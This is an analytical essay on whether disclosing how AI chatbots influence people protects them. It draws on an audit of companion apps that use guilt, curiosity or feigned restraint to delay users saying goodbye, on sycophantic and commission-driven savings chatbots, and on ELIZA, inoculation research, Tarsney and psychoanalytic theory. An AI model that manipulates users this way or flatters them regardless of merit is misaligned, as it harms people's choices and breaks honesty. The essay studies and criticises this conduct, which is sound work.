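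The lever sense of exploitation describes a way of influencing people, and it overlaps heavily with manipulation. The unfair-advantage sense describes what one party gets out of another, which may involve no manipulation. Writers who call an AI product exploitative often mean both, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or confidants. Most of the large apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave.

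Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. In three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it rose above half in the longest conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, and the system can send another message before they do.

To find out how apps use that chance, the researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two researchers classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly. They judged 59% of replies manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. They found none for the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% excludes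 Flourish; with all six apps included, it would be about 31%.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. They recruited 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on GPT-4, told them to send a goodbye, and randomly assigned the companion's reply. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines these results with the audit. Its percentages are shares of the 374 manipulative replies and add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

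| Reply to the goodbye | Share in audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts as if it can physically stop the user | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
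| Claims that leaving will hurt it | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The most effective was the hint, worded as "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which had a large effect on time stayed (d of about 1.0). People who received it sent nearly 16 times as many messages as the control group, but the control group sent almost none, and the extra time came to less than a minute and a half. In a third experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need an established bond.

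Curiosity explained much of the hint's success, while anger led people to send more messages in response to all five tactics, often to tell the chatbot off. Neither guilt nor ratings of enjoyment explained any of the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three-quarters of them the participant repeated the wish to leave, and in 43% the participant was polite about it. After a series of needy messages, one person assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

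Participants in the experiments said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and they had no history with the companion. The data don't show how such messages affect a lonely person who receives them every night. De Freitas and colleagues also don't know where the apps' replies come from. Developers may have written them into prompts, training may have favored them because they keep people talking, or the models may be imitating clingy characters in fiction. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of those may have been playing a possessive role.

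On Klenk's account, whether a reply is manipulative depends on its origin. Replies that a company selects because they delay users who are leaving are plainly manipulative. A line that is only a by-product of role-play, and was not selected for its effect, doesn't meet his first condition, since he excludes accidental influence. A company that discovered the effect and kept the replies because of it would meet both conditions. Flourish's record at least shows that an AI companion can let users leave without such replies.

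There is a fairly strong case that these replies are exploitation in the lever sense. The hint uses curiosity, and several of the others benefit from ordinary politeness, which becomes a weakness when a person extends it to software that has no feelings to hurt.

The experiments provide little evidence about unfair advantage, because participants could leave whenever they liked and lost only a minute or so. The worry is more serious for people who have relied on a companion for years. Klenk points out that they depend on a commercial platform, and that some grieve when an update changes the companion's personality. They can't move the relationship to a competitor. If the company doubled its price for that reason, Benn and Valdman would have grounds to call it exploitation, however openly the company announced the increase. The comfort may still be real, and earlier research by De Freitas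 found that companions reduce loneliness. Under a stricter view like Judith Tormey's, exploiters gain only if their victims lose, so a user who benefits overall has not been exploited. Benn would instead judge the case by whether the price was fair.

### The savings chatbots again

On Klenk's account, the chatbot that secretly sells risky investments is clearly manipulative. It rates the product highly because high ratings sell, so it manipulates the saver even if the product happens to be the best one available. It also exploits a weakness, because the saver can't easily check financial advice and has to trust somebody.

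The chatbot that discloses its commission is no less manipulative. It still mentions the Friday deadline and the regrets of people who waited because those remarks produce sales, and the remarks still exploit the saver's fear of missing out. Under Klenk's definition, even the disclosure can be manipulative, if the firm admits to its commission only because candor wins trust. Many people would see that as a reason to doubt the definition, since the saver has learned something true and important.

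The agreeable chatbot praises the cryptocurrency plan because training rewarded replies that people liked. The praise doesn't depend on whether the plan is good, so this is a clear example of indifference. But Klenk also requires the influence to have a purpose, and the purpose here is to please. Strictly speaking, the chatbot manipulates the saver into feeling good about the conversation, and the investment is a side effect. It is less clear that anyone exploits the saver, unless the company knows that flattery keeps subscribers and relies on their wish for approval.

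None of the three savers is a victim of unfair advantage in Benn's sense, because each can close the chat and leave the money in the bank. Suppose instead that a saver needs $30,000 for an urgent operation, has only $20,000, and can borrow the rest only from the firm behind the chatbot, at a ruinous rate. The chatbot states the rate, the total cost and the firm's profit, and answers every question truthfully.

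Exposure has a different limit in each of these accounts. For Klenk, it changes what the target knows but not why the influencer chose the method, so a disclosed manipulation is still a manipulation. This follows from his definition, just as the opposite conclusion follows from the hidden-influence definition. Exposure can still make the manipulation fail. A saver who reads a notice about sales pressure and dismisses the Friday deadline has been the target of a manipulative act but has lost nothing by it.

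Experiments are needed to tell whether exposing a manipulative tactic weakens it, and the answer may depend on the weakness it exploits. A notice can remove a weakness that consists of not knowing something, but loneliness and fear don't go away when someone points them out. In the companion study, readers rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, yet the hint about one more thing made them no more inclined to quit the app. However, they were rating a written exchange and were not the people who had stayed to hear more from the chatbot.

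The borrower who needs the operation gains least from exposure. The firm has already disclosed everything and the borrower understands the terms when signing, so only a cheaper loan would help.

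## The case that exposure defeats manipulation

Advocates of exposure claim that people usually resist an influence better once they learn how it works, who is behind it or what it is for. Psychologists, marketing researchers and the creator of the first chatbot developed much of the argument long before language models existed.

### Explaining the machine

Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations like a psychotherapist. Programs often dazzle even experienced observers, he wrote, but once someone explains a program's inner workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer sees a collection of simple procedures, thinks "I could have written that", and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his paper to make readers reassess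 ELIZA in this way.

ELIZA works from a script, which is a list of keywords with rules attached. Suppose a user types "You are very helpful."

1. While reading the sentence, the program swaps "you" for "I", which gives "I are very helpful".
2. It finds the keyword "you" and tries the templates attached to it in order. The first looks for "I remind you of" and fails. The second looks for "I are" with any words before and after it, and fits.
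3. The template cuts the sentence into four parts: an empty one, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
4. A reply rule puts the fourth part after a stock phrase, and the program prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The next time this template fits, ELIZA uses the next reply rule on the list, so it doesn't repeat itself until the list runs out. Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" takes priority, and ELIZA can print "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it finds no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on". It can also store a reworked copy of a sentence containing "my" and print it later, after the words "Earlier you said", which a user could easily mistake for attention. The largest script anyone had tried contained about 50 keywords.

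The rules are only part of the explanation. Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption and supplied the understanding that the program lacked.

Weizenbaum saw a danger in this because people were making more and more important decisions in response to computer output. If a program could so easily create an illusion of understanding, it might also create an illusion of "judgment deserving of credibility". Demystification is meant to dispel that second illusion, but he offered no experiment showing that people stop taking a program's advice once they know how it works. He reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People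 Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that people wanted privacy when they confided in ELIZA.

A language model is harder to explain away than ELIZA. Anyone can trace a reply from ELIZA to a particular rule, but a language model computes its replies from billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. Someone explaining the model can describe its training in general and warn that it may praise almost anything, but can't point to the rule behind one piece of savings advice. A user who dismisses a modern chatbot as a bag of tricks also makes a mistake, because its advice may be excellent.

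### Recognizing an attempt to persuade

A theory from consumer research doesn't require people to understand the machine. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. People learn from experience what persuaders want and how they try to get it. *Persuasion and attitude change*, an online summary of this research, lists people's beliefs about which tactics marketers use, how those tactics affect the mind, how well they work and whether they are fair.

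Suppose a chatbot tells a saver that an investment offer closes on Friday. To resist, according to the model, the saver must notice that this remark may be an attempt to persuade, and then infer that its purpose is to stop people from shopping around. The saver now sees the remark as information about the seller rather than the investment, which Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning. Finally, the saver responds, perhaps by ignoring the deadline, arguing against it (a sound investment will still be sound on Monday) or trusting the chatbot less from then on.

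The change of meaning is the strongest part of the case for exposure, and simple probability shows why. Suppose a saver thinks a fund is equally likely to be good or bad. An impartial adviser praises 80% of good funds and 20% of bad ones, so praise is four times as likely if the fund is good:

odds after praise = odds before × (0.8 / 0.2) = 1 × 4 = 4 to 1

The saver should now be 80% confident in the fund. But a seller who praises every fund is as likely to praise a bad one as a good one, so the ratio is 1 and the saver should stay at 50%. Learning about the commission should therefore cancel the effect of the praise, if the saver reasons well and has no other evidence. The same calculation covers a chatbot that praises every plan because of its training, even though there is no scheme to expose. The saver only needs to know that the chatbot would have praised the plan anyway.

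But the calculation applies only to praise and other claims that people accept on trust. If the chatbot says that the fund charges 0.2% a year and the saver can check this, the fact is as useful as before. The saver should only wonder which other facts the chatbot left out. This matters because Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuade mainly by supplying information.

In Friestad and Wright's model, people respond to persuasion in pursuit of their own goals, and they use sales pitches to refine their opinions of the product and the seller. Coping with persuasion, in this model, doesn't have to mean resisting it. Someone may recognize a tactic, consider it fair and buy the product.

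People can fail to recognize manipulation in the first place. *Persuasion and attitude change* cites 2000 work by Campbell and Kirmani, which found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how readily those motives come to mind and how much mental capacity is free. A saver trying to follow an explanation of bond yields may have little capacity to spare. Advocates of exposure can answer that disclosing the motive saves the saver from having to infer it.

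Some evidence from advertising supports this case. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on gains. Those focused on losses were more critical of brands when an advertisement gave subtle signs of manipulative intent, but the two groups rated brands alike when the intent was obvious or when there was no sign of it. When the researchers aroused suspicion beforehand, people focused on gains reacted much as those focused on losses did. An outside prompt can apparently substitute for vigilance, at least in judgments of brands.

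Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people while designing their disclosure interface. One participant had felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me" without knowing how, and the labels naming its tactics made the pushing more apparent. The labels added little when the manipulation was so crude that people had already spotted it.

### Warning people beforehand

A notice during a conversation may come too late, after the chatbot has won the user's trust. Forewarning means telling people beforehand that someone will try to persuade them. Inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s, also gives them practice by showing them a weak version of an argument they may meet, together with a rebuttal, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. McGuire thought it works partly by making people realize their beliefs are vulnerable, which motivates them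 to prepare a defense.

For savings advice, an inoculation might include a warning that chatbots sometimes invent deadlines, a clumsy example, and an explanation that a genuine offer will still be good after a day's thought. The saver then has an answer ready when a chatbot invents a deadline more skillfully.

In a 2010 meta-analysis, John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the results of 54 tests of inoculation. People who received an inoculation message resisted later persuasion better than people who received no message, with a small to medium effect of about d = 0.43. Inoculation also worked better than supportive messages, which give people more arguments for what they already think.

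Two other results support the case for exposure. Inoculation worked about as well against arguments the message had not rebutted as against those it had, so people were not merely reciting answers. Protection was also as strong after a moderate delay as immediately afterwards, although it declined after about two weeks. But messages that made people feel more threatened did not produce significantly more resistance, so inoculation may work for reasons other than those McGuire proposed.

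Protection can extend to other subjects. In *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016), people who received an inoculation message on one topic also changed their minds less when they faced attacks on two of three topics it had not mentioned. This seems to be mainly because they argued back more.

Most of this research concerns people defending an opinion they already hold against a fixed message. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do with $20,000 often has no opinion to defend, and the chatbot can change its argument when one fails. Newer versions of inoculation don't require a prior opinion, because they teach people to recognize techniques rather than defend particular beliefs. In the online game Bad News, for example, players learn common ways of spreading false information, and afterwards they rate fake headlines as less reliable. There are now enough of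 these games and videos for a systematic review, *An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation* (2026). But learning to spot fake headlines doesn't necessarily help people notice a slanted answer in a friendly conversation.

### Tarsney's test

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal for exposure. Tarsney argues that AI should meet stricter standards than we apply to one another. We tolerate advertisers who mention only their product's strengths because we expect this and because humans are roughly equal in persuasive ability. AI systems can produce persuasive material in far greater volume, may become better at it than people, and may win a kind of trust that few advertisers enjoy. Tarsney, for example, trusts navigation apps so blindly that one could easily route him past a particular billboard.

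Tarsney's standard compares what a statement leads people to conclude with what they would conclude under "semi-ideal" conditions. In these conditions, someone has presented them with all the available information relevant to a question, and they have had adequate time to think about it. They may still reason badly. Tarsney chose these undemanding conditions so that researchers could create them, at least approximately, and see what people conclude.

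A statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those the person would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that a saver assigns to an answer before the conversation, r the probability afterwards, and q the one the saver would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The statement is deceptive if it tends to produce

|r − q| > |p − q|

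Suppose a saver thinks a risky fund has a 30% chance of beating a savings account, but would say 40% after studying all the evidence. A chatbot that raises the saver's estimate to 45% has brought it closer to the informed one. A chatbot that raises it to 70% or lowers it to 20% has deceived the saver, even if everything it said was true.

A statement is manipulative if it tends to make someone choose an option that they would judge, under semi-ideal conditions, to be worse than what they would otherwise have chosen. Under this standard, nobody needs to establish what the chatbot or its operator intended, and regulators don't have to decide what is true or good for people. Tarsney worries that if AI systems had to promote correct beliefs and wise choices, they could justify hiding evidence about vaccine side effects or exaggerating the benefits of exercise.

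Tarsney says that manipulation doesn't have to be covert, so his case for disclosure doesn't depend on defining manipulation as hidden. His definition does favor exposure in one respect, because its standard is people's informed judgment, which they should reach almost automatically if they have complete information and ample time. But a brief notice provides very little of either, and only an experiment can show how much it changes people's judgment.

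### Extreme transparency and defensive systems

In principle, researchers could test every chatbot by comparing what people believe before using it, what they believe afterwards and what they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney calculates that testing one model this way would take at least thousands of hours of work, and companies can cheaply keep producing new variants. He therefore proposes giving people more of the information they would have under semi-ideal conditions.

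The first proposal, "extreme transparency", goes well beyond laws such as California's, which require bots to identify themselves. Tarsney would add three requirements, through law or custom, for AI-generated content:

- It would identify the exact version of the model that produced it.
- It would carry a record of the prompt.
- It would carry the full, unedited output, so that a political campaign, for example, couldn't quote a trustworthy model selectively.

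A code attached to AI-generated content could lead readers to a record of the prompt and the exact version of the model that produced it. If a chatbot had secret instructions to sell risky investments, readers would see them immediately in the prompt. The prompt would not reveal flattery that comes from a chatbot's training. Knowing the version would be more useful there, because testers who had found that it praises every plan could warn its users.

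Few people will read prompts, so the second proposal is to build "defensive systems", AI systems that check what other AI systems produce. They would add context to individual statements, such as the fees a sales pitch left out, and flag models or organizations with a record of misleading people. Developers could train them by rewarding notes that bring readers closer to the conclusions people reach after long study. Governments could run them, companies could adopt them as an industry standard, or charities could offer them as browser extensions.

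Interviews by Smith and colleagues suggest that presentation would matter. Participants rarely used a side panel listing every tactic and hidden incentive so far, and found the amount of information overwhelming. They paid more attention to short labels on the messages they were already reading.

Tarsney argues that a note from a defensive system can prevail over a more capable persuader because it is generally easier to lead people toward their informed judgment than away from it. Evidence and time already push them in that direction, whereas a deceiver has to keep them from certain facts and keep its lies consistent. He notes that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets. The argument is weaker against a persuader that only selects convenient truths, because it has no lies to keep consistent. He also concedes that a dangerous AI system might need to succeed only once or twice.

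The plan has practical weaknesses too. A defensive system that makes up facts would itself do harm, and one trained with a political bias would spread that bias under an official label. Transparency rules are hard to enforce when anyone can download a powerful model and run it privately. Tarsney calls his approach "minimal paternalism" because it bans nothing and leaves people to judge for themselves. The approach depends on people responding reasonably, or at least not disastrously, after hearing both sides.

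### A right to know

One argument for disclosure is that companies owe it to people to tell them who is trying to influence them, even if knowing this doesn't change what they believe or choose.

Suppose a patient takes a friend's advice about a dentist and later learns that the dentist paid the friend for it. The dentist is excellent, and the patient would have gone there anyway. The patient still has a legitimate complaint, because they had no chance to decide whether to take paid advice. A patient who knows about the payment can ask another friend, object, or hold the right person responsible if the treatment goes wrong.

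El-Sayed and colleagues come close to this view when they write that deception and lack of transparency "inherently carry high levels of process harm", meaning damage to the way a person decides. Their reason is that both always circumvent a person's capacity for rational decision-making. The argument from a right to know goes further, because it applies even when the person would have reasoned just as well without the disclosure.

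American consumer law requires less disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception*, which sets out how the agency judges misleading business practices, covers omissions only if they are "material", which roughly means likely to affect what consumers do. A hidden sponsor who changed nobody's decision would pass this test but still violate a right to know.

Such a right needs limits, since nobody is entitled to an account of everything that shaped a model. The strongest candidates for disclosure are the facts that would affect whether someone wants to deal with the speaker at all: that it is a machine, who pays for it and what it has been instructed to achieve. Disclosing these facts doesn't give a company permission to frighten its customers. The right is a claim about what people are owed, so an experiment in which labels changed nobody's mind would not refute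 it, though it would be a good reason not to rely on labels for protection.

### What exposure should do if the case is right

The claim that exposure protects people can be wrong, and its supporters' arguments imply results that experiments can check.

| If exposure works as its advocates think | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| People who understand a disclosure shift less toward the chatbot's objective than people who talk to the same chatbot without one | They understand it and shift just as much |
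| Revealing the chatbot's purpose or tactics helps more than revealing that it is AI | All disclosures have the same effect, or none |
| Disclosure helps most when people had not already noticed the influence | It helps equally whether or not they had noticed |
| Revealing a seller's interest weakens praise and pressure more than facts people can check | Praise and pressure remain as effective as before |
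| Learning how chatbots work makes people rely less on unsupported advice | They describe the system correctly but follow the advice anyway |
| Practice in spotting tactics carries over to new topics for at least a week or two | It helps only with the examples used in training |

Lower trust in the chatbot would not confirm any of these, because people can distrust an adviser and still follow its advice. A smaller shift in belief can also be misleading, because savers who respond to a warning by rejecting good and bad advice alike will shift less but may end up further from what they would conclude with full information. To apply Tarsney's standard, researchers would also have to give some participants the relevant evidence and time to study it, then check whether the disclosure brings the other participants closer to the conclusions that group reaches.

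## The case that people can know and still be moved

In 1966 Weizenbaum claimed that a program loses its magic once someone explains it. A year later he published a story that suggests otherwise. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA over a long period, and one day she asked to try it. He wrote that she knew it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He told the story again in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he concluded that a brief encounter with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people."

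### The search for the secretary

The story depends on Weizenbaum's own account. David Berry's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, describes searching the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the woman. Berry found lists of support staff from those years but couldn't match a name to the story. Later writers often identify her as the "young lady" in the ELIZA conversation that Weizenbaum published, although he introduces the two separately. Someone who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told the project that they were the same person, but nobody has confirmed this.

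The published conversation isn't a plain transcript either. In a typescript from March 1965, the woman answers ELIZA's question about whether coming will help by saying she hopes to get along better with her father. In the printed version, she answers that she needs some help, and the conversation now mentions a mother. Berry thinks Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations, but still considers it clear that the secretary used ELIZA, because the 1967 account says so directly.

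Even if everything happened as Weizenbaum told it, his secretary's request that he leave reveals little about what she thought of ELIZA. Few people want their employer reading over their shoulder while they write something personal, whether to a program or in a diary. Her wish to confide in a program is still notable, but "delusional" is a poor word for her, because by Weizenbaum's own account she knew what she was using.

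### Illusions without false beliefs

The media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" describes such cases better. It refers to illusions that belong to the normal working of a medium, so that people can hardly tell them apart from the medium itself. In *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, Natale (2024) argues that theories of deception concentrate too much on cases where communication has gone wrong, such as ordinary fraud, which depends on a false belief. The victim of a fake bank email, for example, sends a password because the bank seems to be asking for it.

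Natale takes cinema as his model. A projector shows a series of still pictures, and viewers see movement even though they know how films work. Engineers could produce this effect because scientists had studied human vision for decades. He thinks chatbots fit people's social habits much as films fit human vision. ChatGPT displays its replies word by word, as if someone were typing them, and Natale cites the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who counts this small detail among the reasons for its success.

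A voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa comes with a name, a voice and a manner of answering, and its users imagine the rest of the character. Different people imagine different characters, which makes the product feel personal to each of them. A familiar voice also makes a new device easier to live with. Natale cites research on the companion app Replika which found that users can become strongly attached to it while well aware that it is software.

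Correction works by replacing a false belief with a true one. If the bank's customer learns that a thief wrote the email, they no longer have a reason to send the password. A filmgoer who learns how a projector works still sees movement, because seeing it never depended on a mistaken belief about projectors. If a chatbot's warmth affects people in the same way, telling them that it has no feelings won't stop the effect, because they were moved without believing that it does.

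But the comparison with film doesn't show that an illusion influences what people do once they recognize it. Viewers keep seeing the illusion, but they know it isn't real, so they don't call the police about a murder on screen. Similarly, a saver who asks a chatbot for advice may feel that someone friendly is talking and still discount what it says about cryptocurrency. Natale shows how that feeling can persist, but whether it also influences the saver's decision is a separate question.

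He is also not entirely consistent about what users know. He writes that they can believe and disbelieve in a medium at the same time, but also that deceived people are usually unaware of the deception. Both statements can be true if they concern different things. Followers of an influencer may know that the posts are staged without noticing how close they feel to the person who posts them. In that case exposure can still help, because a notice could draw attention to the feeling.

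Natale insists that banal deception isn't harmless. He suggests it can have deeper consequences than obvious fraud because people seldom question it, and he thinks users of digital platforms tend to overestimate how much control they have. He doesn't require anyone to have intended the effect, since outsiders can rarely trace a design feature to a particular decision. This makes the concept easy to apply to a chatbot that flatters people because of its training, but also very broad. It covers telephone calls and music files as well as Facebook, so calling something banal deception doesn't tell us whether to worry about it.

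### ChatGPT users who noticed false answers

*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used Natale's concept to study how people react to false, inaccurate or misleading answers from ChatGPT. The study surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and remembered receiving deceptive answers. About 54% had encountered oversimplified answers, 47% outdated ones and 16% fabricated stories.

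After these experiences, 54.1% kept using ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. Only 8.6% said they always checked its answers. People who rated their knowledge of language models as extensive or expert were more inclined to keep using it, although this result (p = 0.006) narrowly misses the study's threshold of 0.005, which accounts for multiple comparisons. About half of respondents held ChatGPT's designers responsible for misleading output, while 10% blamed users.

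The researchers then interviewed 12 of the respondents. Some had begun with little trust and gained more as they discovered what ChatGPT was good for, while others lost trust when they noticed mistakes. Many became more cautious without giving it up.

People can sensibly keep using a tool that sometimes fails, as they do with weather forecasts. Someone may stop asking ChatGPT for academic references and go on asking it for recipes. The 54.1% would show that people knowingly go along with deception only if the survey had found them acting on answers that they believed to be false. Nearly half of the respondents did cut back or stop, and the true share may be higher, because the survey left out anyone who had given up ChatGPT more than six months earlier.

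The survey also covers only part of Natale's theory. He counts a chatbot's false statements as banal deception when they result from its normal operation, but users can check and correct false statements. His more distinctive claim is about the sense of talking to somebody, and the survey had no questions about that.

### "I know well, but all the same"

Psychoanalysts use the term disavowal for knowing that something is untrue while continuing to act as if it were true. Sigmund Freud described it in a 1927 paper about a boy who believes that his mother has a penis and then discovers that she does not. The boy, Freud wrote, has "retained that belief, but he has also given it up." In adulthood, a fetish may take the place of the missing penis.

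One can doubt this story and still recognize the pattern, which the French psychoanalyst Octave Mannoni found in many other places. In his 1960s essay *I Know Well, but All the Same*, Mannoni recalls a patient of Freud's whose fortune-teller had predicted that his brother-in-law would die of shellfish poisoning that summer. The patient knew that his brother-in-law had survived the summer, but he still thought the prediction had been wonderful.

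Mannoni's main example comes from *Sun Chief*, the autobiography of Don Talayesva, a Hopi man. Hopi children were taught that the masked dancers who visited their village, the Katcinas, were spirits who wanted to eat them. When the children were about ten, the dancers appeared without masks and turned out to be their fathers and uncles. Talayesva was shocked and angry. The adults then explained that the real Katcinas had danced in the village in the old days but now came invisibly and lived in the masks. Talayesva later saw a Katcina when he was ill, and hoped to return as one after his death. Mannoni concludes that the adult form of the belief was founded on the unmasking, even though the unmasking looks like the end of the belief.

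He distinguishes disavowal from repression, in which a person keeps a thought out of consciousness. People who disavow something can say both halves of the sentence aloud. They say "but all the same" only because they already know the truth, and hearing it again does not change the second half. If users relate to chatbots this way, critics have no hidden belief to expose.

The Hopi story has another possible explanation. The elders took off their masks, but they also taught the children that a man can wear the mask while the spirit is present in it. Someone who accepts this has replaced one belief with another that the unmasking can't refute, so they don't hold contradictory beliefs. Something similar could happen when experts demystify a chatbot. A saver who is told that it is only a statistical model may stop thinking of it as a friend and start thinking of it as an impartial calculator,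 which could make its advice more persuasive.

People outside the secret of a mask needn't be simple dupes, although Mannoni's account suggests that masks divide people neatly into believers and those in the know. *Performing opacity*, a study of male initiation among the Bassari of Guinea, finds that the ritual works largely by creating uncertainty, putting the uninitiated in an unsettling situation where they have to recognize that the initiates' identity is complex. The study doesn't establish what Hopi children believed.

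### Seeing through it and going along

Theorists of ideology long assumed that people support an unfair social order because they misunderstand it, so showing them how it works should remove their reason for going along. In *Critique of Cynical Reason*, a German bestseller of the 1980s, the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk argued that this approach had stopped working because people had already absorbed the criticism. He called their condition "enlightened false consciousness." They have doubts about what they do, but they carry on because they have livelihoods to protect and expect that somebody else would do it anyway.

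The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek took up Sloterdijk's idea and summed it up as "they know very well what they are doing, but still, they are doing it," in a passage reproduced on No Subject, an online encyclopedia of psychoanalysis. Some critics of the concept of ideology argue that ideology can hardly matter when so few people have faith in politicians and institutions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Slavoj Žižek*. Žižek agrees that the old model of false consciousness fails, but he thinks cynical distance is how ideology works today, because people who mock the system and still comply with it keep it going as well as believers would.

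A saver might joke that a chatbot would call any plan bold and well thought out, and still invest as it suggests. Joking about the flattery may even make the saver easier to sway, since people who feel too clever to be fooled see less reason to be careful.

Black (2025), in *Examining the Mechanism of Disavowal and its Two Forms*, argues that Žižek treats two attitudes as one. Cynics distance themselves from a belief by attributing it to someone more naive. They hang a horseshoe over the door, call it nonsense, and take comfort in not being the sort of person who believes in horseshoes. Fetishists, in Black's sense, don't need this distance. They know both what the object is and how it appears to them, and they accept both. A person who says "it's only software, and I love talking to it" sounds more like a fetishist than a cynic.

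Black also draws on the claim that knowledge can increase enjoyment, and points to people who smoke or drink too much while fully aware of the harm. These examples are weak because addiction explains much smoking without any theory of disavowal, and many smokers have quit after learning about the risks.

Sloterdijk's cynics raise a different difficulty, because their behavior may not need a psychological explanation. An employee whose company requires her to use a chatbot she distrusts knows the truth and responds sensibly to pressure. Further criticism of the chatbot won't help her, but a change in the company's rules would. To find out whether a case is like hers, researchers could remove the pressure and see whether the behavior stops.

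### The chatbot that says it isn't a person

Žižek has applied the theory of disavowal to chatbots. In a column published in The Jordan Times as *The post-human desert* (2023), he compares them to decaffeinated coffee because they offer a friendly neighbor who adapts to the user's needs, without the risks of a real neighbor. Users know they aren't talking to a person, he writes, but it feels as though they are.

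Black (2024), in *Can AI Lie?*, recounts how Žižek asked a chatbot whether he should be a communist. It replied that it was an AI without opinions and that the choice was his. Žižek accepts that the reply was true but calls it a lie, because the chatbot spoke as if it were a person while saying that it wasn't one. A human user thinks, "I know it's a machine, but still." The chatbot states only the first half of that thought and conveys the second half by talking.

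Black explains this with the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's distinction between what a sentence says and the position from which someone says it. The sentence "I am lying" seems impossible until we separate the "I" who speaks from the "I" in the sentence. Black argues that in people the two never quite coincide, and that this gap makes human lying possible. A chatbot has no such gap, and he worries that its frank, neutral admissions lead people to accept its answers without question.

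Calling the reply a lie stretches the word, since nobody has tried to make Žižek believe anything false. But the argument still contains a useful idea about disclosure. When a chatbot says "I have no opinions," the fluent first-person sentence may strengthen the impression that it does have them. If so, the same information should work better outside the conversation, say in a plain banner that doesn't use the word "I." Researchers could show one group the banner and another the chatbot's own statement, then compare how far people follow the chatbot's advice. If the two had the same effect, the first-person voice would matter much less than Žižek thinks.

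He makes a bolder claim in *Why We Remain Alive Also in a Dead Internet* (2025). Many users know they are talking to a machine, he writes, and "this very knowledge makes it easier" for them to talk without restraint. He relies mostly on the example of a friend who prefers ChatGPT's polite attention to conversation with people, who can be inattentive and snappy. A simple experiment could test the claim. Researchers could give all participants identical replies, tell half that a person writes them and half that software does, and compare how much each group reveals.

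If Žižek is right, telling people that a chatbot is a machine could make some of them easier to influence, because they would tell it more about their fears and finances. They wouldn't have to be confused to do this. A machine doesn't gossip or look shocked, which is a sensible reason to be frank with it. The danger is that they forget about the company behind the chatbot, which may keep what they type. Weizenbaum's secretary could ask him to leave the room while she used the program he had built, but chatbot users can't exclude the company in the same way.

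### An authority that makes mistakes

In *The Subject of AI*, Black and Johanssen (2025) ask why people treat chatbots as authorities even though they have heard that chatbots make errors. Their answer relies on what Lacan called the big Other, an imagined authority that people take to stand behind language, customs and rules. People speak and behave as if it were listening. Lacan also described patients who assume their psychoanalyst knows the truth about them, and called the analyst's role the "subject supposed to know."

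They argue that ChatGPT's design encourages users to give it this role. It has an empty box that accepts any question, pauses as though thinking, and always answers. Mistakes don't necessarily end the fantasy, because Lacan's big Other is already incomplete and people still want it to exist. On this view, even users who try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules are treating it as an authority, because they wouldn't bother to provoke it otherwise.

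The journalist Karen Attiah questioned Liv, a Meta chatbot that presented itself as Black and queer. It told her that its developers were mostly white and included no people of color. When she pointed out that it had claimed Italian American roots to another user, it admitted the inconsistency and thanked the conversation for making it "reclaim" its actual identity. Exposure within the chat became more material for the character, but it was effective outside the chat, where Meta removed Liv after a public outcry.

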